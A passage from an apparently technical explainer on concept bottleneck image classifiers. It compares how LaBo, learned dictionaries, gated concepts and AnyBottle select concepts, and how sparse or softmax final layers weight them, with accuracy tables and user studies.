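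To calculate coverage, Yang and colleagues take each phrase in the class's pool, find the highest cosine between its text vector and that of any phrase already chosen, and add up these cosines. Suppose the pool for a bird contains "black cap", "dark crown" and "long bill". The first two have a cosine of 0.9, and each has a cosine of 0.5 with "long bill". Choosing "black cap" alone gives a coverage of 1 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 2.4. Adding "long bill" raises it to 2.9, while adding "dark crown" raises it to only 2.5 because "dark crown" is so similar to "black cap".

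Since coverage depends only on text, it also reflects how often GPT-3 mentions each feature. If 40 sentences mention the cap and two mention the bill, a phrase about the cap scores much higher, regardless of which feature is easier to see in the photographs.

The total score for a set of chosen phrases is

F = α × (sum of D over the chosen phrases) + β × coverage,

where the weights α and β set the balance between the two.

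### The greedy search and its guarantee

There are more than 10⁶⁹ ways to choose 50 phrases from a pool of 500, too many to try. Yang and colleagues use a greedy search, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the phrase that raises F the most. Choosing 50 phrases this way takes fewer than 25,000 comparisons.

A greedy search can go wrong if an early choice rules out a better combination. Two properties of the score limit the damage:

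- A score is submodular if a phrase never adds more to a large set than it would have added to a smaller set contained in it. In the bird example, "dark crown" adds 2.4 to an empty set but only 0.1 once "black cap" is there.
- A score is monotone if adding a phrase never lowers it.

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that if a score has both properties and is zero for the empty set, greedy selection of k phrases reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score for k phrases.

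F as written is not monotone, although Yang and colleagues describe it that way. D(c) is never positive, so each new phrase can lower the first term. Adding log N to every D(c), where N is the number of classes, makes all the values non-negative. Every candidate gains the same amount, so the search still picks the same phrases. The guarantee then holds for the adjusted score, provided that the cosines between phrases are not negative.

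The guarantee does not cover accuracy or whether a phrase is true of its class. It also applies to each class separately, so two similar bird species can end up with nearly the same 50 phrases.

Yang and colleagues tune the weights on validation images and arrive at an α of about 10⁷ or 10⁸ and a β between 0 and 15. With an α of 10⁷, the advantage of 0.0196 in the badger example adds 196,000 to the score. The coverage of a 500-phrase pool cannot exceed 500, so even a β of 15 adds at most 7,500. With these weights, coverage would affect only the choice between phrases with almost equal discriminability, unless the code scales the two terms in a way the formula omits.

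### How much selection changes accuracy

Yang and colleagues compared the full score with simpler ways to choose 50 phrases per class. The table gives accuracy averaged over 11 datasets, by the number of training images per class.

| Selection method | 1 image | 4 images | 16 images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.24% | 70.42% | 78.29% | 85.06% |
| Highest similarity to the class | 54.59% | 67.17% | 77.32% | 84.88% |
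| Coverage only | 59.73% | 70.82% | 78.90% | 85.60% |
| Discriminability only | 60.99% | 70.93% | 77.90% | 85.31% |
| Both (submodular) | 63.03% | 71.88% | 79.10% | 85.71% |

The full score beats random selection by 3.8 points with one image per class, but by only 0.65 points with all the training images. Random selection is a stronger baseline than it sounds because it draws from phrases that GPT-3 wrote about the class.

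Choosing the phrases most similar to the class is worse than choosing at random. A phrase such as "has feathers" probably matches every photograph of a sparrow, but it matches other birds equally well. Combining coverage with discriminability helps most when images are scarce, which is hard to reconcile with the tuned weights if they are taken literally.

The number of phrases matters more than how Yang and colleagues choose them.

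| Phrases per class (k) | 1 image | 16 images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.89% | 69.61% | 78.95% |
| 5 | 52.54% | 75.62% | 83.83% |
| 10 | 58.00% | 77.43% | 84.66% |
| 25 | 61.72% | 79.04% | 85.26% |
| 50 | 63.03% | 79.10% | 85.71% |

With all the training images, going from 5 to 50 phrases per class adds less than two points of accuracy and makes the list ten times as long, so k = 5 looks like the better choice for someone who wants to read the model. But with a single image per class, the same change adds more than ten points.

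### What people made of the selected phrases

Yang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to flag non-visual and nonsensical phrases and to match the phrases to photographs. Each worker saw a phrase with 12 photographs and marked the ones the phrase described. Two of the 12 were controls from other classes, included to catch careless answers.

For factuality, the other ten photographs showed the class that the phrase is supposed to describe. For groundability, they were the ten images that CLIP scored highest on the phrase. Low factuality means the phrase describes the class poorly, and low groundability means people and CLIP disagree about where the phrase applies.

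| Average over 11 datasets | Submodular selection | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 24.0% | 22.8% |
| Groundability | 14.1% | 22.5% |
| Non-visual phrases | 4.8% | 5.6% |
| Nonsensical phrases | 8.0% | 9.6% |

Selection raised factuality slightly but lowered groundability a great deal. Outside ImageNet, factuality rose on five datasets and fell on five, while groundability fell on nine of the ten. The largest drop was on human actions, from 29.9% to 8.1%. On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues found that selection raised both ratings.

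They suggest that selection favours more specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to match to images, especially when they combine several properties. The selection rule itself may also be a cause, because D(c) is high for any phrase whose CLIP scores differ between classes, whatever the reason. Among hundreds of candidates, some will separate the classes well because CLIP responds to something other than what the words mean, and choosing phrases with the highest D will tend to select them.

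The final layer connects every phrase to every class, so a class can use phrases chosen for another. One of the three highest-weighted concepts for the CIFAR-10 class "horse" is "large bed in the back for carrying cargo", which presumably came from the pool for trucks.

### Learning a small dictionary and looking up its phrases

LaBo's list grows with the number of classes, because every class gets at least one phrase of its own. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) instead fix K, the total number of phrases for the whole dataset, which can be smaller than the number of classes. They did so because they had found that long lists of GPT-3 phrases classify images about as well as random words do, which suggested to them that such lists are highly redundant.

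Their method first learns which directions in CLIP's space separate the classes and then looks for phrases that point in those directions:

1. They create K trainable vectors in CLIP's space, which they call a dictionary, with a linear classifier on top. They train both to predict the class of each training image. At this stage the vectors have no names.
2. During training, a penalty keeps the vectors close to the region of the space where the text vectors of GPT-3's phrases lie.
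3. After training, they go through the vectors one by one and replace each with the phrase that has the highest cosine similarity to it, skipping phrases they have already used.
4. They score all images on the K phrases and train the linear classifier again.

The penalty uses the Mahalanobis distance. If μ is the mean of the phrases' text vectors and S is their covariance matrix, the distance of a dictionary vector e from the phrases is

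√((e − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (e − μ)).

This measures distance relative to how much the phrases vary in each direction. A step of 0.2 counts as 2 in a direction where the phrases have a standard deviation of 0.1, but as 20 where it is 0.01. Without the penalty, a vector might separate the classes perfectly but have no phrase near it. With 32 phrases on CUB, the penalty raised accuracy from 55.9% to 60.3%, but with 8 or 16 phrases, accuracy was slightly higher without it.

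Yan and colleagues tested other ways to choose 32 phrases from the same pool, using CLIP's ViT-B/32 as the backbone. K-means groups the text vectors into 32 clusters and takes the phrase nearest to each centre. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the main directions in the text vectors and takes the phrases closest to them.

| Selection method | CUB | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average similarity to the images | 18.00% | 62.79% |
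| K-means | 32.76% | 64.41% |
| SVD | 35.83% | 64.99% |
| Random | 40.58% | 64.34% |
| Learned dictionary | 60.27% | 66.30% |

On birds, the learned dictionary scores almost 20 points higher than random selection, while the two methods that select for variety in the text do worse than random. Many of the differences between phrases don't help tell birds apart, and only the learned dictionary uses class labels to find the ones that do. On CIFAR-100, the choice of method makes little difference, perhaps because the classes are so varied that almost any 32 phrases separate them.

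The 32 bird phrases include near-duplicates and other flawed descriptions. Six mention a white throat, including "distinctive white throat" and "distinctive white throat patch", because the search forbids only exact repeats. One phrase, about male mallards having a green head, names one of the 200 species. Another describes a tail as shorter than that of "other pelican species", which nobody could check in a photograph of one bird.

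The phrases also don't have to come from a pool written for the dataset. When Yan and colleagues replaced the bird phrases with phrases that GPT-3 had written about ImageNet's classes, 32 of them gave 60.4% accuracy on CUB, about the same as before. ImageNet includes many birds, which probably helps. But a search that starts from directions in the feature space can select any phrase that lies in the right direction, whether or not it suits the species.

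People saw only a modest difference between learned and random sets. Yan and colleagues showed workers pairs of four-phrase sets for CIFAR-10, one learned and one random, and asked which was more useful for telling the classes apart. The workers preferred the learned set in 31.6% of votes and the random set in 19.0%, and called the rest a tie.

### Choosing concepts for each image

When a whole dataset shares one list of concepts, most of the phrases on it are irrelevant to any particular image. *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023) keeps LF-CBM's filtered lists and adds a gate for each concept that turns it on or off separately for every image.

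If v is CLIP's vector for an image, the probability that concept j is on is

q_j = σ(w_j · v),

where w_j is a learned vector and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into a probability. The model draws a 0 or a 1 with this probability and multiplies the concept's CLIP score by it. The final layer therefore receives a zero for every concept that is off. Because a hard 0 or 1 gives the optimiser no gradient, training uses values between 0 and 1 that are usually close to one end.

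Nothing so far pushes the gates to close, so Panousis and colleagues add a penalty to the classification loss. For each gate, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) between the gate's probability of being on and a fixed probability, α = 0.0001, multiplied by β = 0.0001. (LaBo's α and β are different quantities.) A gate that is certainly on has a divergence of log(1/0.0001), or about 9.2, while a gate that is certainly off has almost none. Each open gate therefore adds about 0.0009 to the loss, and training keeps it open only if its concept reduces the classification loss by more than that.

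The table shows results with CLIP's ViT-B/16. The published averages are percentages of each list, converted here into numbers of concepts.

| Dataset | Concepts on the list | Concepts on per image | Accuracy without gates | Accuracy with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | about 2 | 94.45% | 95.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | about 28 | 79.00% | 80.50% |
| CUB | 211 | about 28 | 75.10% | 79.50% |
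| Places365 | 2,202 | about 176 | 54.40% | 52.58% |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | about 314 | 77.90% | 79.30% |

The gates switch off between 87% and 98% of the concepts, and accuracy rises on four of the five datasets. On ImageNet, an average of 314 concepts stay active, which is still far too many for a user to read, so the user sees only those that contribute most.

Panousis and colleagues interpret an open gate as meaning that the concept is present, but the gates are trained only with class labels, and nothing connects w_j to the meaning of concept j. The gate for "a red head" could learn to open for any image where opening it helps the final layer. The gates are also computed from the whole image vector, which may contain information that the concept scores lack. Their pattern of ones and zeros can therefore pass information about the class to the final layer, which may explain some of the rise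 in accuracy.

Yan and colleagues found that a linear classifier can be almost as accurate with only the on/off pattern of phrases as with their CLIP scores. For each bird photograph, they kept the scores of the 32 highest-scoring phrases and set the rest to zero. The classifier reached 49.4% accuracy on the 200 species, and 49.0% when they also replaced the 32 remaining scores with ones. CLIP's scores determined the pattern in this experiment, whereas Panousis's gates can learn a pattern that suits the task.

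Panousis and colleagues present the gates as an alternative to setting sparsity thresholds by hand, but α and β play a similar role. On CUB, the share of active concepts ranged from 14% to 38% depending on α, β and the learning rate. The setting with the most active concepts was also the most accurate, at 82.2%.

The gates also cannot correct a concept that CLIP misses. They can suppress a score that is too high, but if CLIP scores a visible concept near zero, multiplying that score by one does not raise it. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) uses the same kind of gate to recognise AI-generated images and checks how much the selected concepts depend on the random seed. This check is useful for any gated model because two training runs might reach the same accuracy with different concepts.

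Selection for each image does not have to involve the class labels. SpLiCE, which Rocchi-Henry and colleagues describe in their survey of related methods, looks for a few phrases whose text vectors add up to the image's vector. If the phrases have text vectors t_j, it finds the coefficients a_j that minimise

‖v − Σ a_j t_j‖² + λ Σ |a_j|.

The second term pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer phrases. The regression that Yamaguchi and colleagues run for each image has a similar purpose. Because SpLiCE chooses phrases without using the classes, its choice cannot secretly encode the label, as a trained gate can. However, it may leave out a small detail that separates two species, since such a detail contributes little to the image's vector.

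### Letting a black-box classifier guide the choice

*AnyBottle*, published in October 2026, adds one concept at a time, choosing the next one based on the current bottleneck's mistakes. It chooses from the 8,192 units of a sparse autoencoder, so the concepts have no names until after selection. The teacher that guides it is an ordinary two-layer network trained on features from the same frozen backbone.

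Each round has four steps:

1. Predict the teacher's outputs from the concepts chosen so far, using linear regression. The part that the regression cannot predict is the residual.
2. Take the images with the largest residuals and find the patches that matter to the teacher but not to the current bottleneck. Concepts that are active in those patches form a shortlist.
3. Score each concept on the shortlist by how well its activations line up with the residual, and add the best one.
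4. Retrain the bottleneck's classifier.

The score in step 3 is ‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖, where c_j is the list of concept j's activations on all images and R is the residual. As an invented example, suppose there is a single output and its residuals on four images are (1, 1, −1, −1). A concept with activations (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 2/√2 ≈ 1.41. A concept active only on the first image scores 1, and one equally active on all four scores 0. The first concept scores highest because it is active only on the two images where the bottleneck's output is too low.

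Selection ends when the bottleneck's accuracy on validation images comes within 0.1 percentage points of the teacher's, or when further rounds no longer help. In the ablation, the researchers also replaced the whole procedure with random choices from the pool. The gaps in the table are differences from the teacher's accuracy in percentage points, with every class counted equally.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts, guided | Gap, guided | Concepts, random | Gap, random |
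|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 10 | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |

On the five datasets of everyday objects and flowers, random selection came about as close to the teacher as guided selection, but needed up to five times as many concepts. On skin lesions, both methods used about the same number of concepts, and guidance reduced the gap to the teacher by more than nine points. Useful concepts for this task are probably rare in the pool, since the autoencoder was first trained on general web images before the researchers adapted it to each dataset.

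After selection, the researchers train the final classifier with nested dropout. At each step they keep a random number of concepts, starting from the first discovered, and set the rest to zero, so the classifier learns to work with any number of leading concepts. For a new image, it can add concepts one at a time in that order and stop once it is confident enough. It needed two active concepts to reach 90% confidence on a photograph of a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95% on a photograph of an ice bear.

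The teacher limits this method because concepts are selected to make the bottleneck agree with it. If the teacher recognises ships by the water around them, selection will favour a concept for water. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that people could catch such shortcuts when they review the concept names.

### Comparing total counts

LaBo uses 50 phrases per class by default, which comes to 350 phrases for seven types of skin lesion, 10,000 for CUB and 50,000 for ImageNet. LF-CBM uses 211 concepts for CUB and about 4,500 for ImageNet. Even with one phrase per class (k = 1), LaBo uses 200 phrases for CUB, six times as many as Yan's smallest competitive list.

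The CUB results make the cost of a short list clearer when grouped by backbone.

| CLIP backbone | Design | Total concepts | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | LaBo, k = 50 | 10,000 | 81.90% |
| ViT-L/14 | Learned dictionary | 32 | 74.99% |
| ViT-B/16 | Gated concepts | 211, about 28 on per image | 79.50% |
| ViT-B/16 | Learned dictionary | 32 | 63.70% |
| ViT-B/32 | LaBo, k = 2 | 400 | 62.61% |
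| ViT-B/32 | Learned dictionary | 400 | 64.05% |
| ViT-B/32 | LaBo, k = 1 | 200 | 60.93% |
| ViT-B/32 | Learned dictionary | 32 | 60.27% |

With the largest of these backbones, cutting the list from 10,000 phrases to 32 lowers accuracy by about seven points and reduces the final layer from two million weights to 6,400. The accuracy comparison is approximate because Yang and colleagues set aside a third of the training photographs for validation. With 32 phrases, switching from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 raises accuracy by almost 15 points, far more than going from 32 phrases to 400 does with ViT-B/32.

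In the gated model, around 28 concepts are active for a typical bird, close to the learned dictionary's 32. But the 28 change from image to image, so checking the whole model requires reading all 211 concepts and working out when each gate opens. The dictionary uses the same 32 phrases for every prediction, although each phrase has to help separate many species.

Methods designed to use few concepts do not always do so. For flowers, *AnyBottle* uses 166 concepts, compared with LaBo's 5,100 phrases. But for seven types of skin lesion, *AnyBottle* uses 447, more than the 350 LaBo uses on a similar dataset.

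## The final layer that weights concepts for each class

The final layer has one weight for every pair of class and concept. On ImageNet, that is about 4.5 million weights for LF-CBM and 50 million for LaBo, too many for a person to read. PCBM and LF-CBM push most of the weights to exactly zero, so that each class depends on a short list of concepts. LaBo keeps every weight and is designed to give the largest ones to phrases that describe the class.

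### The elastic-net penalty

Yuksekgonul and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues both train the final layer with an elastic net, which adds a penalty on large weights to the classification loss. Training minimises

Σ L(W_F g(f(x_i)) + b, y_i) + λ Σ (α|w| + ½(1 − α)w²).

The first sum runs over the training images. L is the cross-entropy loss, y_i is the class of image i, and b holds one constant per class. The second sum runs over every weight w in W_F. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α, which is unrelated to LaBo's α, sets the balance between the absolute value and the square. Both papers use α = 0.99, so the penalty comes almost entirely from the absolute value. They scale the terms slightly differently, which mainly affects the λ needed to produce a given number of zero weights.

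The zeros come from the penalty λ|w|. If the loss for a single weight w is lowest at a and rises by ½(w − a)² as w moves away from a, adding this penalty makes the best value a − λ when a is above λ, a + λ when a is below −λ, and exactly 0 otherwise. This rule is called soft thresholding. With the penalty ½λw² instead, the best value is a/(1 + λ), which is 0 only if a is 0. The table shows both rules for λ = 0.3.

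| Weight without a penalty | Absolute-value penalty | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.15 |
| −0.10 | 0 | −0.08 |

Cutting a weight from 0.02 to 0.01 reduces the absolute-value penalty by as much as cutting it from 0.82 to 0.81. Even a small weight therefore stays nonzero only if it lowers the loss fast enough to offset the penalty. The squared penalty falls by less and less as the weight shrinks, so it doesn't push the weight all the way to zero.

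The small squared term matters when two concepts have nearly the same scores. If "stripes" and "black and white" had identical scores on every image, the absolute-value penalty would be the same whether one had a weight of 0.6 and the other 0, or each had 0.3. The sum of squares is 0.36 in the first case and 0.18 in the second, so the squared term makes the total penalty lower for the even split. At α = 0.99 this effect is weak. When two concepts have similar but not identical scores, training will often keep one and drop the other, so a zero weight is poor evidence that a concept is irrelevant to a class.

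### Fitting the layer with GLM-SAGA

LF-CBM fits its final layer with GLM-SAGA, a solver that Wong, Santurkar and Madry introduced in 2021 in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent estimates the slope of the loss from a small batch of images at a time. These estimates are noisy, and the noise keeps knocking weights off zero. GLM-SAGA reduces it by storing old gradients:

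1. It computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of images.
2. It subtracts the gradient that the same images gave the last time it used them, and adds the average of the stored gradients for all images. The corrected gradient is right on average, and its noise dies away as the weights settle.
3. It moves the weights a small step against the corrected gradient.
4. It applies soft thresholding to every weight, which sets the small ones to exactly zero.

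Storing a gradient for every image takes a manageable amount of space because the layer is linear. An image's gradient is the error in each class's predicted probability multiplied by the image's concept scores. The solver already has the concept scores, so it needs to store only the errors, which are one number per class for each image.

GLM-SAGA can also fit a series of models with decreasing values of λ, which gives the user a range of sparsities to choose from. It begins with a λ so large that every weight is zero and starts each new fit from the previous solution.

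For LF-CBM, Oikarinen and colleagues choose λ so that each class has 25 to 35 nonzero weights, which they found keeps decisions readable and accuracy good. They report that this is 0.7% to 15% of all weights, depending on the number of concepts, although 25 of CIFAR-10's 128 concepts would be about 20%. The ImageNet model has 34,550 nonzero weights. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tune the penalty on held-out training images instead of aiming for a particular number of nonzero weights.

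### Reading one class score

As in the cardinal example, each concept contributes its score multiplied by its weight, and the class score is the sum of these contributions plus a constant. In LF-CBM, a concept score of 0 means the image is average for that concept. The table shows how to calculate an invented score for "red-headed woodpecker".

| Concept | Concept score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
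| "a red head" | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.40 |
| "black and white wings" | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| "a rosy breast" | −1.2 | −0.5 | 0.60 |
| "a long tail" | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.10 |
| "a sharp beak" | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | | | 0.10 |
| Class score | | | 3.60 |

The concept "a rosy breast" counts in favour of the woodpecker because the bird scores low on it and its weight is negative. Oikarinen and colleagues label such a contribution "NOT a rosy breast". Their explanation of a real photograph of this species includes both that label and "a red head", which contributed most.

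The contributions explain why the class score is high, which is slightly different from why the model chose this class over the others. Suppose a second woodpecker has a weight of 0.7 for "a red head". The red head then adds 2.10 to that bird's score, so it accounts for only 0.30 of the gap between the two species' scores. Comparing the contributions to two similar classes helps explain why the model chose one over the other.

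The weights also show which concepts the model associates with each class, independent of any particular image. In the ImageNet model, citrus fruit counts towards both "orange" and "lemon", while orange colours favour "orange", and yellow colours and limes favour "lemon". In the model for scenes, "a high elevation" supports both "mountain" and "snowy mountain". Snow and ice distinguish "snowy mountain", but the model relies on "lava" and "crater" for "mountain", which suggests that it has learned to associate that class with volcanoes.

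### LaBo's softmax weights

In LaBo, Yang and colleagues train a matrix of unrestricted numbers and pass it through a softmax, which exponentiates the numbers in a list and divides each result by their total. The resulting values are positive and sum to 1. LaBo has no penalty that would make any of them zero.

The paper is inconsistent about which numbers go into each list. Its text describes a softmax along the concepts axis, so that each class's weights sum to 1 over all the concepts. The printed formula for class y and concept c is

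exp(W_yc) / Σ exp(W_y′c),

where the sum runs over the classes y′, so each concept's weights sum to 1 over all the classes. The version in the text seems likelier. Under the printed formula, some classes could collect more total weight than others, and because CLIP's raw scores are nearly all positive, those classes would have an advantage on every image. But this is only an inference from the design, and the paper alone does not settle which version produced the results.

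Both versions allow only positive weights. LaBo can therefore give "a rosy breast" less weight for the red-headed woodpecker than for other birds, but it cannot treat the phrase as evidence against the woodpecker.

Yang and colleagues give each class higher starting values for the phrases selected from its own pool than for other classes' phrases. For example, if these values were 1 and 0, the softmax would give each of the class's own phrases e, or about 2.7, times the weight of any other phrase. With 50 phrases per class and no shared phrases, a class's own phrases would hold 31% of its weight on the seven skin-lesion classes, but only 0.27% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

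Even 0.27% is enough to rank the classes. If S_y is the total score of class y's own phrases, the starting score for class y is proportional to

Σ S_y′ + (e − 1) S_y.

The sum over all the classes is the same for every y, so only S_y affects how the classes rank. LaBo therefore initially picks the class whose own phrases fit the image best. This starting point helps most when there are few training images. The two versions of the softmax give the same ranking until training begins.

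The starting values also affect which phrases end up with the most weight, even with all the training images. When Yang and colleagues used random starting values instead of the usual ones, crowdworkers found that the top phrases fitted 14.1% of the photographs of their class, down from 24.0%. But agreement between people and CLIP about where a phrase applies rose from 14.1% to 20.2%. For skin lesions, however, the top phrases fitted their classes better after a random start.

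The softmax makes a large difference to accuracy. Averaged over 11 datasets with all the training images, LaBo reached 85.71% with the softmax and 81.32% without it. Replacing the softmax with a sigmoid gave 81.42%, and a ReLU gave 68.01%. The softmax probably helps by making good weights easier to find, since an unrestricted matrix can already take any values that a softmax can produce. A linear probe also has unrestricted weights, but it reached 87.38% with a carefully tuned penalty.

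### What sparsity costs

Oikarinen and colleagues trained LF-CBM with and without the sparsity penalty. They also trained a sparse final layer directly on the backbone's features. Both sparse models have 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. The "standard" column shows the ordinary classifier, which uses neither concepts nor sparsity.

| Dataset | Standard | Sparse layer on features | LF-CBM, sparse | LF-CBM, dense |
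|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.80% | 82.96% | 86.40% | 87.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.10% | 58.34% | 65.13% | 67.93% |
| CUB | 76.70% | 75.96% | 74.31% | 74.25% |
| Places365 | 48.56% | 38.46% | 43.68% | 48.25% |
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.35% | 71.95% | 74.09% |

Making LF-CBM's final layer sparse lowers accuracy by between one and five points on four of the datasets. It doesn't lower accuracy on CUB, where Oikarinen and colleagues say the dense model begins to overfit. On Places365, the dense model is nearly as accurate as the standard model, so almost all of the loss there comes from sparsity rather than from the concepts.

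A sparse layer on the raw features does worse than LF-CBM on CIFAR and Places365, even though LF-CBM computes its concept scores from those same features. This is probably because the sparsity limit applies only to the final layer. Each concept score is a weighted sum of all the features, so a class score built from 30 concepts can still depend on every feature, while one built from 30 raw features depends only on those 30.

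How much this matters depends on the backbone's training. The backbones for CUB and ImageNet were trained to separate the same classes they are tested on, so a few dozen of their features can contain most of the information needed to identify a class. The sparse layer on features beats LF-CBM by 1.7 points on CUB and 2.4 on ImageNet. The backbone is CLIP's ResNet-50 for CIFAR and a network trained on ImageNet for Places365. Neither was trained to separate the classes in those datasets, so the useful information is probably spread over many features. LF-CBM combines these features into concepts chosen for the classes, such as "a bathtub" for scenes.

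On CIFAR-10, LF-CBM has only 128 concepts to choose from, while the backbone has 1,024 features, so a larger choice of inputs does not explain the result. But the experiment does not show how much of the benefit comes from meaningful concepts and how much from mixing features. Replacing the concept layer with random mixtures of features, at the same sparsity, would separate the two.

Because the two sparse models are similarly accurate, Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck does not reduce accuracy. This holds when the backbone was trained on another task, but on CUB and ImageNet the concepts themselves reduce accuracy slightly.

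### The number of effective concepts

Two bottlenecks can differ in accuracy simply because one uses more concepts per class. In the VLG-CBM paper, Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models at the same number of effective concepts, or NEC:

NEC = (nonzero weights in W_F) / (number of classes).

LF-CBM's ImageNet model has 34,550 nonzero weights across 1,000 classes, so its NEC is about 35. LaBo applies a softmax to its weights, which leaves none at zero, so its NEC equals its total number of concepts, from 350 for skin lesions to 50,000 for ImageNet.

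A high NEC can make the concepts almost irrelevant to accuracy. If there are at least as many concepts as features and the concept directions span the feature space, then for any linear probe W there is a final layer W_F with

W_F W_c = W,

where W_c is the concept layer. The bottleneck can then copy the probe exactly, whatever the concepts are called. LF-CBM has 4,505 concepts for 2,048 features on ImageNet, and 2,202 concepts for 2,048 features on Places365, so its dense models could in principle do this. A class limited to five concepts generally cannot, because it can reach only the directions that five concepts can build.

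The next table compares Oikarinen's results for LF-CBM with those that Srivastava and colleagues obtained at an NEC of 5. The CIFAR models use CLIP's ResNet-50 as their backbone, and the models for the other two datasets use backbones trained on each dataset's own classes.

| Dataset | LF-CBM, dense | LF-CBM, NEC 25–35 | LF-CBM, NEC 5 | VLG-CBM, NEC 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.50% | 86.40% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
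| CIFAR-100 | 67.93% | 65.13% | 56.52% | 65.73% |
| CUB | 74.25% | 74.31% | 53.51% | 75.79% |
| ImageNet | 74.09% | 71.95% | 60.30% | 73.15% |

On ImageNet, cutting LF-CBM's concepts per class from thousands to about 35 lowers accuracy by two points, and cutting them further to five lowers it by almost twelve more. On CUB, accuracy falls by 21 points, all from the cut to five. VLG-CBM with five concepts is more accurate than LF-CBM with 25 to 35 on all four datasets, although its detector labels also pass on information about the class.

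NEC is an average, so it can hide differences between classes, such as one that uses one concept and another that uses nine. It also doesn't measure the length of the whole concept list, since 1,000 classes with five concepts each could use up to 5,000 different ones. And it counts only the weights in the final layer, not the dense mixing of features inside each concept score.

### Which explanations people preferred

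Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether sparsity makes explanations seem better to users. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw an ImageNet photograph with explanations from two models and chose the more reasonable one. Each explanation listed the five concepts that contributed most. The study used 350 photographs that all four models classified correctly, and three raters judged each comparison.

Workers preferred sparse LF-CBM to the standard dense ResNet-50 in 64.2% of ratings, and to the ResNet-50 with a sparse final layer in 65.2%. Excluding every worker who had given a contradictory answer raised these shares to 74.4% and 78.8%. Some of this preference may reflect the names that CLIP-Dissect gave the ResNet's units.

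But the raters had little preference between sparse and dense LF-CBM, although Oikarinen and colleagues had expected them to prefer the sparse model. They suggest that the two models often have similar top-five lists, and that the display hid the difference between them. In a sparse model, the top five concepts often account for 60% to 70% of the decision, while in a dense model they account for a few percent. For one photograph of a poodle, nearly all of the dense model's class score of 25 came from more than 4,500 concepts outside the top ten.

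The raters saw only the names of concepts with positive scores and positive weights, not how much each concept contributed. The study can therefore show which list looks more plausible, but not whether the list is complete, which sparsity is meant to ensure. A short list from a dense model may look just as reasonable while leaving out most of the reasons for the prediction.

### Editing the weights by hand

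Because people can read the final layer, they can also correct it. Oikarinen and colleagues sort their ImageNet model's mistakes into four types: a wrong or ambiguous label, a missing concept, a wrong concept score, and a wrong weight. They edit weights only for the last type, where the concept scores look right but the model still picks the wrong class.

They choose a concept that is strongly active in the image and matters for the correct class but not for the wrong one. They then add Δw to the correct class's weight for that concept and subtract Δw from the wrong class's weight. If the wrong class leads by Δa and the concept's score is z, the edit changes the gap by 2zΔw. Setting

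Δw = (Δa + m) / 2z

therefore leaves the correct class ahead by a margin m, usually between 0.2 and 2.

"Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models" describes correcting a hamper misclassified as a shopping basket by editing the weights on the concept "made of rope or string", chosen because hampers are more often woven. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shopping basket leads by 0.6, the concept's score is 2.5, and the desired margin is 0.4. The weight change for each class is then Δw = (0.6 + 0.4)/(2 × 2.5) = 0.2. Adding Δw to the hamper's weight raises its score by 0.5, and subtracting Δw from the basket's weight lowers its score by 0.5, so the hamper wins by 0.4.

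Five such edits, which changed ten weights, raised validation accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. They corrected 38 predictions and made 17 others wrong, a net gain of 21 images out of 50,000. The edits affect only ten classes, which have 500 validation images in total, and Oikarinen and colleagues report the gain as 4.2% of those images. But they kept these five edits because they helped, and they measured the gain on the same validation set they used to check the edits, so the gain on new images would probably be smaller. The study is stronger evidence that a person can trace and fix a particular mistake than that editing weights by hand is a practical way to raise accuracy.

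Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave people the easier task of deleting concepts that a class should not depend on. They built nine five-class classification tasks like those in their other editing experiment. In one, every training picture of a keyboard also showed a cat, but the test pictures did not. Thirty machine-learning practitioners and researchers saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class and chose which to remove. The instructions suggested removing concepts that seemed unrelated to the class but did not name the misleading one.

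On average, participants removed 3.65 concepts per task in 34 seconds. The table shows accuracy on the affected class, averaged over the nine tasks.

| Method | PCBM | PCBM-h |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.0% | 64.2% |
| Random removal from the top ten | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Removal by participants | 71.9% | 73.6% |
| Greedy removal using test accuracy | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| Retraining on images like those in the test | 82.4% | 85.6% |

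Averaged across tasks, all 30 participants improved the model, and eight improved it in every task. Removing concepts at random made it slightly worse, so the gain came from the participants' choices. The gain varied widely between tasks. For PCBM, accuracy on keyboards rose from 52% to 79%, while accuracy on paintings, which had always appeared with lamps, rose only from 58% to 61%. The test sets had 50 images per class, so a single image changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points.

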